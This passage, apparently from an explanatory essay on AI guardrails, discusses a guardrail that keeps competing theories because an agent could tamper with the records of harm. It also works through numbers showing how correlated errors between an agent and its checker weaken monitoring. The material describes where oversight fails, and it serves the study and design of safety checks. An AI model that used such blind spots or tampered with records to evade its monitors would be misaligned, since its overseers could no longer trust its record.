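Bengio and colleagues deal with the problem partly by keeping two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system records harm. Both make the same predictions about the data as long as the recording works, so more data can't separate them. If α is small enough, both stay on the list, and the guardrail blocks an action if either predicts too high a risk of harm. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But once a recording fails, the wrong theory starts to fit the data better.

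Each added check is open to the same objection, so no chain of checks gives certainty. A check only has to catch some of the agent's errors to be useful, and whether it does depends on how often the check and the agent fail together. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to proofs by using a second theorem prover to verify the one that produces its monitors.

### What independence is worth

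Suppose the car's camera misses heavy traffic 10 percent of the time, and a checker with its own camera does too. The car slows down if either of them registers heavy traffic. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. In general, if p and q are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the probability that both fail is

pq + ρ√( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) ).

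With two such cameras, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so even a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the rate of joint failure.

A shared cause can produce a much higher correlation. Suppose low sun blinds both cameras on 5 percent of heavy-traffic trips. On the rest, each camera independently misses the traffic about 5.3 percent of the time, so each still has an overall error rate of 10 percent. They fail together with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3 percent. The table compares this with other choices, assuming traffic is heavy on 20 percent of trips.

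| Checker | Both miss heavy traffic | Trips that break the ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% (the car's camera alone) | 2% |
| Camera with independent errors | 1% | 0.2% |
| Camera that low sun also blinds | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Radar that misses 20 percent, independently | 2% | 0.4% |

The radar is a worse sensor than the second camera but a better checker, because low sun doesn't affect it. Adding a third camera that low sun also blinds would reduce joint failures only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent.

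To measure this correlation, engineers need a separate record of the traffic, such as a count by people standing at the roadside. When both cameras miss a crowd, they agree, and the log shows nothing unusual. With independent errors, exactly one camera misses the crowd on 18 percent of trips with heavy traffic, but with the shared sun problem this falls to 9.5 percent. An auditor who only counts disagreements could mistake this drop for better accuracy.

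A second check also adds false alarms. If each camera independently mistakes light traffic for heavy 5 percent of the time, the car slows down unnecessarily on almost 10 percent of trips with light traffic.

Different sensors don't help if the agent and the checker use the same categories. A camera and a radar that both count people will both classify twelve toddlers as light traffic, even if their measurement errors are independent. A restraining bolt with a rule about children's ages could catch this mistake, but only if someone realises that age matters.
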